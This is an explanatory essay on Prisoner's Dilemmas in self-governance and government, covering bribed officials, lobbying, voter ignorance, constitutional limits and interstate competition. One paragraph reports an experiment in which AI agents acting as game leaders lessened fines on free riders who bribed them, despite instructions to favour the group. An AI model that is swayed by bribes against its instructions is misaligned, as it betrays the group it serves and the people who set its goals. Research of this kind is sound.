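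An official with the power to punish can also take bribes not to use it. Suppose an official catches every overgrazer and is supposed to fine each one 2 units, but will accept a bribe instead. Overgrazing earns a herder 1 extra unit, so a herder still gains from it if the bribe is less than 1. The official gets nothing when everyone obeys, and therefore has a reason to charge 0.9. Both herders then overgraze, pay the bribe and lose 0.9 each. Raising the fine to 10 would not help as long as the herders trusted the official to keep the bribe at 0.9.

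In a 2017 experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, players could offer money to the leader who had the power to punish them. The possibility of bribery cut contributions to the public good by about a quarter. Giving leaders more power to punish usually increases cooperation, but here it reduced cooperation. Making the leaders' conduct public helped in some conditions and made things worse in others, particularly where leaders were weak and the public good brought little return.

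Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, found similar problems when AI agents played a version of this game. Leaders based on one model imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered bribes, even when told to put the group's earnings first. Leaders based on another model were offered few bribes but set penalties so badly that the group lost much of the gain from cooperation. When one player kept free riding and offering the leader a small bribe, publishing everyone's conduct lowered the group's earnings. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it shows that an enforcer's honesty is not enough if it judges penalties badly.

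Herders who have hired an enforcer can dismiss him for taking bribes, but only if they find out. Two herders can do this more easily than a whole country can replace its officials.

### Where an authority has the advantage

Rules that people make for themselves become harder to agree on as a group grows. A single herder can block Ostrom's contract by refusing to sign, just as a single resident can block the levee that all 100 must pay for. Monitoring also takes more work in a larger group. If everyone checks on everyone else, two herders make two checks and 100 herders make 9,900, while one inspector could visit each of the 100 once.

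A large group can hire its own inspector, but each member would like the others to pay for him, whereas a government can pay him out of taxes. Ostrom found that long-lasting systems of self-governance shared some features, including clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties that start small. Some larger systems also organised small groups within bigger ones, which lets neighbours watch one another while a wider body settles disputes between groups.

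Rules people make themselves are also harder to enforce against strangers. A fisher in Alanya who took someone else's place had to face the others in the coffeehouse that evening, but a visitor who fishes there for a day does not. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, strangers sometimes punished one another, but a screen showed them what everybody had given. On an open coast, somebody has to identify the visitor and be able to penalize him. An official with the power to seize a boat can do that more safely than a group of fishers can.

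An authority can also bind people who refuse to join. If the account by Çelik and Sağbaş is correct, Alanya's leading residents gained more from the old disorder than they would have from fair turns, so they would not have agreed to any contract that treated everyone equally. The other fishers could have paid them to agree, but that would have rewarded them for taking the best sites. The authority that overcame them could also have used its power to protect them, so it matters whether officials support the fishers who want fair rules or the people who already control the fishery.

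The case for an authority is also strong when a group's decisions harm people outside it. Talking helped the Colombian villagers in part because the people who gathered the firewood also drank the water. If the dirty water had flowed to another village, the gatherers would have had much less reason to discuss it.

Suppose the two herders keep to their contract and earn 20 units between them, but their animals muddy a stream and 500 villagers downstream lose 0.1 units each. The villagers lose 50 units in total, so leaving the meadow empty would be better. They could offer the herders a little over 20 to stop grazing, but each villager would want the others to pay. Ostrom (1998) accepts that larger authorities have advantages in resolving conflicts, gathering scientific knowledge and protecting resources that extend far beyond one community. A government could protect the stream by limiting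 the herd, if its officials had more reason to listen to 500 villagers who each lose a little than to two herders who each stand to lose 10.

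## Does government face Prisoner's Dilemmas of its own?

Before a government can protect the villagers' stream, people must set it up, and its officials and voters must choose good policies. Defenders of markets argue that each of these steps can involve a Prisoner's Dilemma as serious as the ones government is meant to solve.

### Who would keep an agreement to obey?

Hobbes thought that people could escape a war of all against all only by agreeing to obey a ruler. Critics call this circular, because people who cannot keep an agreement to leave one another alone seem unlikely to keep an agreement to obey. They may not need the ruler if they can keep agreements.

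Repeated dealings might give people a reason to keep an agreement to obey a ruler, a possibility that *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* examined in 1981. But this solution is awkward for a follower of Hobbes because, as Taylor argued, people who care enough about the future to keep obeying a ruler may also care enough to keep the peace without one.

Jean Hampton replied, in a 1986 book on Hobbes, that founding a state is an easier game than the one the state solves. *Critical Notice*, Zenzinger's review of the book, sets out the argument. Suppose people have already chosen a ruler and two of them are deciding whether to obey. Someone who refuses alone faces the combined strength of the ruler and the other person. The table ranks each person's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

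| | Second person obeys | Second person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First person obeys** | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| **First person refuses** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Obeying is the dominant strategy, and when both obey, both get their best outcome. Even people who never think beyond today would do it.

They still have to choose the ruler. Each would most like to rule, but would rather live under the other than have no ruler. Suppose ruling is worth 3, being ruled 2 and having no agreed ruler 1. There are two equilibria, one with each in charge. If they choose separately, and each backs himself two-thirds of the time, they fail to agree five times in nine. But neither gains by sabotaging an agreement once they reach it, so they can bargain or hold a series of votes.

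The ruler also needs police. Everyone wants dangerous criminals caught but would like others to take the risk. Hampton argues that this is not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, because one more recruit may determine whether the police force works. The problem resembles the levee that needs only 60 payments, where the difficulty is deciding who will pay.

Zenzinger objects that Hampton's explanation of why people fight undermines her explanation of how they make peace. Hampton thinks people fight because some are short-sighted and the rest, who are prudent, cannot safely trust strangers. But short-sighted people would not make concessions today in return for favours later, or switch their votes to a candidate with a better chance. So only prudent people could found the state, but if everyone were prudent, there would be no war to end.

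Hampton therefore needs a population with enough short-sighted people to cause a war and enough prudent ones to stop it. Suppose peace is worth 3 and fighting is worth 1, and that a stranger will cooperate only if he is prudent and recognises that the other person is too. If prudent people recognise one another half the time, they should keep the peace once they make up more than half the population. If they recognise one another 70 per cent of the time, about 36 per cent of the population is enough. (Zenzinger's thresholds are 60 and about 42 per cent, but he counts some strangers twice.) In these cases, a war would continue only if prudent people made up no more than half the population, and they would then have to force a ruler on everyone else.

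Prudent people could be a large majority and still fight if they were worse at recognising one another. If they recognised one another 30 per cent of the time, the war would go on until about 83 per cent of people were prudent. But people who recognise potential allies so rarely might also struggle to found a government together.

Gregory Kavka replied that a ruler can stay in power because each subject expects the others to obey. Suppose obeying costs a subject 3 units, and disobeying brings a penalty of 10 if other subjects help to impose it. If the chance of the penalty equals the share of the others who obey, each subject does better to obey whenever that share is above 30 per cent. This is an assurance game, so the ruler doesn't need everyone's loyalty as long as subjects expect enough of the others to obey.

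Kavka and Hampton show that the circularity objection is not decisive. But Kavka's reasoning explains equally well why people obey a tyrant they all hate, because each is afraid to be the first to rebel. Since this fear can be enough to make people obey, their obedience is weaker evidence that a government makes them better off.

### Ten groups and one budget

CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Governments and markets in a democratic society* says that a government is distinctive because it can act for everyone and compel obedience, not because its officials are less selfish than other people. Organised groups can try to use that power for their own advantage.

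Suppose a country has ten such groups, including farmers, steelmakers and teachers. Each can win a programme by lobbying, and each programme is worth 100 to the group's members but costs 150. All ten groups share the cost equally through taxes, so each pays 15 for every programme that passes.

| Number of other groups that lobby | Result for a group that lobbies | Result for a group that does not |
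|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | -75 |
| 6 | -5 | -90 |
| 9 | -50 | -135 |

Lobbying leaves a group 85 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten lobby, each gets a programme worth 100 and pays 150 in taxes, for a loss of 50. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 85, R = 0, P = -50 and S = -135. The time and money spent on lobbying would add to the loss.

Dwight Lee uses the same structure in a column for the Foundation for Economic Education's magazine, *Ideas on Liberty* (2002). When only a few groups live at others' expense, they do well, but their success attracts more groups until everyone is trying it. All would gain by going back to producing things, but no group wants to stop first.

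Bankruptcy law offers a real example. When a company cannot pay its debts, each creditor wants to seize its property before the others do, although they might recover more in total by keeping the business together. American federal law makes them wait. But Block-Lieb points out in *Congress' Temptation to Defect* that the law does not stop creditors from lobbying Congress to change it in their favour. She argues that this lobbying has not produced the best legislation for creditors and debtors as a whole. The law may still be worth having, since it stops the race to seize property.

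### The voters' part

Lobbying would be less profitable if voters watched more closely. Lee argues that they don't because voting puts them in several Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Suppose a town of about 10,000 voters is considering a programme that would cost each voter $100 in tax and provide $40 of benefit. If the others are as likely to vote for it as against it, the chance that one vote decides the result is about 0.8 per cent, and it is lower if opinion is less evenly split. Voting against the programme therefore saves a voter at most 48 cents on average. If finding out what the programme would do takes $10 worth of time, nobody has a financial reason to do so, although everyone would gain if they all did. Economists call this rational ignorance. The time it takes to vote creates a similar problem.

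Many people vote anyway because, Lee argues, they enjoy expressing support for a good cause. Suppose a voter gets $1 of satisfaction from supporting the programme, which promises to help the poor. That is more than the 48 cents the vote costs on average. But if a majority vote for the programme, everyone loses $60.

Once a programme exists, taxpayers would also have to check how officials spend the money, and each would rather leave this to somebody else. A small group that benefits from the programme can organise much more easily, so it can make sure the money goes to its members.

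This explains well why voters might tolerate waste, but it does not show that they usually choose it. People can also enjoy voting for honest budgets or against special favours. When people vote expressively, a mistaken vote does the individual voter little harm, but the mistakes could go in either direction. Lee supports the theory with polls that find people poorly informed about politics.

In his previous column for FEE, Lee said that government solves a dilemma only by creating others that are commonly worse. He uses examples to explain how government might create them, but he doesn't measure whether the new dilemmas are worse than the ones it solves. He accepts that enforcing property rights and defending the country can be worth the cost, and says the important question is how much government to have.

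### Can a constitution stop the lobbying?

All ten groups would gain from a rule banning such programmes, since each would go from losing 50 to losing nothing. If only five groups had learned to lobby, each of them would be 25 ahead and would fight the ban, while the other five would each be losing 75. The lobbying groups favour a ban only when there are at least seven of them, so reform may become easier as the damage spreads. Clark and Lee are hopeful for historical reasons. They think people have exploited noble concerns for more than a century to win privileges at public expense, but that the growth of government can be reversed.

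James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, argued that only limits in a constitution could do this, because organised groups dominate ordinary lawmaking. Sutter (2003), in *Durable Constitutional Rules and Rent Seeking*, gives two reasons why constitutions might be different. People find it hard to predict how a lasting rule will affect them, so they are more likely to agree on one that is good for everyone. And taxpayers, who are difficult to organise, have to organise only once.

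The same groups can also lobby over the constitution, but Sutter argues that they will free ride on one another when they do. Suppose ten groups compete for a single subsidy worth 100, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on lobbying. In equilibrium, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, which leaves an average profit of 1. A ban on the subsidy would therefore cost each group only 1, and each would prefer the others to pay for the campaign against it. If taxpayers were organised well enough to fight as though they had 10 at stake, they would get the ban about 91 per cent of the time.

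The reply is weaker when one group already has the subsidy and no rivals for it, because that group stands to lose the full 100 and has nobody to free ride on. If both sides' chances still depended on their spending, the same taxpayers would get their ban only 9 per cent of the time.

Sutter finds that a ban can reduce wasteful lobbying even if people can challenge it as often as an ordinary law. A lasting ban helps more only if groups must compete for the subsidy repeatedly and the future competitors are different from today's, so that they are not yet there to oppose the ban.

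Someone also has to enforce the constitution, and governments usually appoint the judges. An essay in Cato Unbound compares constitutional limits to a chastity belt whose wearer can reach the key, so the lock does little more than cause delay. Martin and Thomas (2015), in *The Treason of Rules*, add that politicians can get round a constitution without breaking it, by leaving its words unchanged and introducing new rules that defeat its purpose.

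### Would people vote to end their own dilemma?

The herders in an earlier example would both vote for a fine on overgrazing, because each could see that the fine would make the other hold back. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017) tested whether real people would see this. In the main experiment, 768 students at two American universities played in groups of six. Most began with five rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, one against each other member of their group.

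| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 9, 9 | 3, 11 |
| **First player defects** | 11, 3 | 5, 5 |

The alternative was the same game with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. Nobody received the revenue.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
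| **First player defects** | 7, 2 | 1, 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but it makes cooperation the dominant strategy, so selfish players would earn 8 each with the tax and 5 each without it. Real players behaved much as the theory predicts. When a computer then chose the game at random, people who had started without the tax cooperated 92 per cent of the time with it and 16 per cent without it.

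Yet 53.6 per cent of the 528 people who could vote chose the game without the tax. In the groups that voted, players averaged 7.74 points a round with the tax and 5.90 without it, so most people had voted for the game in which players earned fewer points.

The value of the tax depends on how much it changes other people's behaviour. Someone who always plays the dominant strategy does better with the tax if it raises the others' cooperation rate by more than 50 percentage points. The actual rise was 76 points, but voters who had started without the tax expected only 35 on average. Those who expected the smallest change were the most likely to reject the tax.

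The experimenters ruled out several other explanations. A preference for the familiar game does not explain the result, because half of the people who started with the taxed version voted to give it up. Their instructions had described the difference as a subsidy, so dislike of the word "tax" does not explain it either. In some groups, the computer followed the vote of one member chosen at random, which gave everyone a one-in-six chance of deciding. People in those groups made the same mistake, so it did not depend on thinking that their votes wouldn't count.

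A correlation between beliefs and votes could still have arisen because people made up beliefs to justify their votes. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 192 students, that changed beliefs directly. The researchers fixed each person's moves and had a computer play the other side by copying the cooperation rates of earlier groups. Before voting, half the participants saw results from groups that had cooperated 50 per cent of the time in both games. The other half saw results from groups that had cooperated 17 per cent of the time without the tax and 83 per cent with it.

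All this information was true, and people were randomly assigned to see different parts of it. Of those who saw no difference, 76 per cent voted against the tax, compared with just under 42 per cent of those who saw the large difference. This is strong evidence that misjudging other people's reactions caused many of the mistaken votes. Generosity or spite cannot have been the main cause, since nobody else's earnings depended on the vote.

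Experience also reduced opposition to the tax. In groups that voted before each of five rounds, it fell from 51 to 28 per cent, and the share of people playing without the tax fell from 45 to 10 per cent. But nearly three-quarters of those who still opposed the tax at the last vote had already played with it, and most of them had seen enough cooperation to know that they were better off with it.

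These findings give some support to both sides. Voters can reject a policy that would help all of them, even when no lobbyists or corrupt officials are involved. But the policy they rejected was a compulsory tax that raised their earnings even though the experimenters discarded the revenue. The experiment shows how coercion can help, but not how often it does, because it leaves out the people who would run a real tax.

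The mistake can favour either more or less government. Dal Bó and colleagues expect voters to overrate policies whose benefits are immediate and whose costs come from people's reactions. They suggest that voters may like rent controls because they overlook the effect on housing supply, and may dislike carbon taxes because higher prices are easier to foresee than lower emissions. Students at elite universities made these errors in a very simple game, so real policies could confuse people more. However, real voters can listen to experts and campaigners, though politicians may find it easier to repeat a popular mistake than to correct it.

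### Competition between governments

Governments can also face a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Suppose two states each have strict pollution laws. A state that relaxes its laws suffers 6 units of harm from smoke. If it is the only one to do so, it also attracts factories worth 10 from the other state, so it gains 4 overall and the other loses 10. If both relax their laws, neither attracts any factories and each loses 6. Relaxing the laws is the dominant strategy, so both states do it and end up worse off than if both had kept their strict laws. This "race to the bottom" is a common argument for national minimum standards.

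The law professor Richard Revesz argued in the 1990s that competition between states usually has better results. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, sums up the economics behind this view as the familiar case for competition over monopoly. Revesz accepts that competition may make environmental laws less strict, but thinks less strict laws may be better.

A state does not have to attract factories by letting them pollute. Suppose a factory would pay local residents 10 in wages but do them 6 in harm. Equipment that prevents the harm costs 4, and the factory will go elsewhere unless the residents cover this cost, for example by accepting lower wages. Covering it leaves them with 6, whereas letting the factory pollute leaves them with 4, the full 10 in wages minus the 6 in harm.

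| | Equipment costs 4 | Equipment costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **State requires the equipment** | 6 | 2 |
| **State does not require it** | 4 | 4 |

The state does best to require pollution-control equipment when it costs less than the harm it prevents, and not otherwise. Competition leads the state to the right choice because its own residents bear both the cost of the equipment and the harm from pollution. Revesz also argued that a national pollution standard would not end the competition, since states could still compete in other ways, such as by cutting taxes.

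Swire replies that this depends on officials measuring costs and benefits perfectly, pollution staying inside the state, and politicians doing what residents want. Officials can easily count wages, but not the harm from smoke. If they notice only 3 of the 6 units of harm, letting the factory pollute seems worth 7, so they don't require equipment that costs 4. Residents may be too poorly organised to object, while the factory's owners have good reason to lobby.

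Smoke that crosses the border brings back the dilemma. Suppose half of each state's smoke drifts into the other, and the equipment costs 4.

| | Second state requires equipment | Second state does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First state requires equipment** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **First state does not** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each state does better by not requiring the equipment, whatever the other does, because it saves 4 and bears only 3 of the harm. But both would be better off if a national law required it.

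Most of the failures Swire expects can occur without a Prisoner's Dilemma between states, so Revesz could be right about the game and still be wrong about the result. These failures do not always make laws too weak. Local opposition to a waste plant can keep it out of every town even when its total benefits exceed its costs, which Swire calls a race to the bottom in reverse. A national government can also measure harm badly or give in to lobbyists. Pollution that crosses state lines is therefore the clearest of his reasons for national rules.

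Policies can be judged by moral standards as well as by efficiency. Early in the twentieth century, many Americans opposed child labour on moral grounds, but the industrial northern states worried that strict laws would send factories to the South. Congress eventually set national minimum standards, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. People who opposed child labour on moral grounds would have wanted to end it even if it had been shown to be profitable for a state.

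### Comparing one imperfect institution with another

The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) concludes from failures of this kind that a market failure cannot by itself justify government action. Neither markets nor governments produce ideal results, so the case for intervention "must always be comparative". Its example is an American Covid-19 relief bill. The Senate Republicans' original version contained about $29 billion of military spending, including money for attack helicopters. Anyone who weighed the pandemic against a perfectly designed relief bill would have been using a bill that Congress was not considering.

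Harold Demsetz similarly criticized what he called the "nirvana" approach in 1969, which judges real institutions against an ideal one. His criticism also applies to defenders of markets who judge government this way. The ten lobbying groups are a reason to reject a levee tax only if the residents could get a levee another way or would do better without one.

Comparing government with voluntary pledges requires estimates of how often each fails and how badly. Suppose that a good levee again gives each resident $500 of protection for $250, and that voluntary pledges have a 30 per cent chance of funding it. If residents get refunds when pledges fall short, each gains $75 on average. A government is certain to build something, but it may build a bad levee that costs each resident $350 and provides only $250 of protection.

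| Chance that the government builds a bad levee | Average gain from the tax | Average gain from pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $215 | $75 |
| 30% | $145 | $75 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 |
| 70% | $5 | $75 |

The government does better as long as the chance of a bad levee is below one-half. If better-designed pledges succeeded 60 per cent of the time, they would be worth $150 on average, and the government would do better only if the chance of a bad levee were below about 29 per cent. Two people could therefore agree that the residents face a Prisoner's Dilemma but disagree about the tax because one trusts the local council more.
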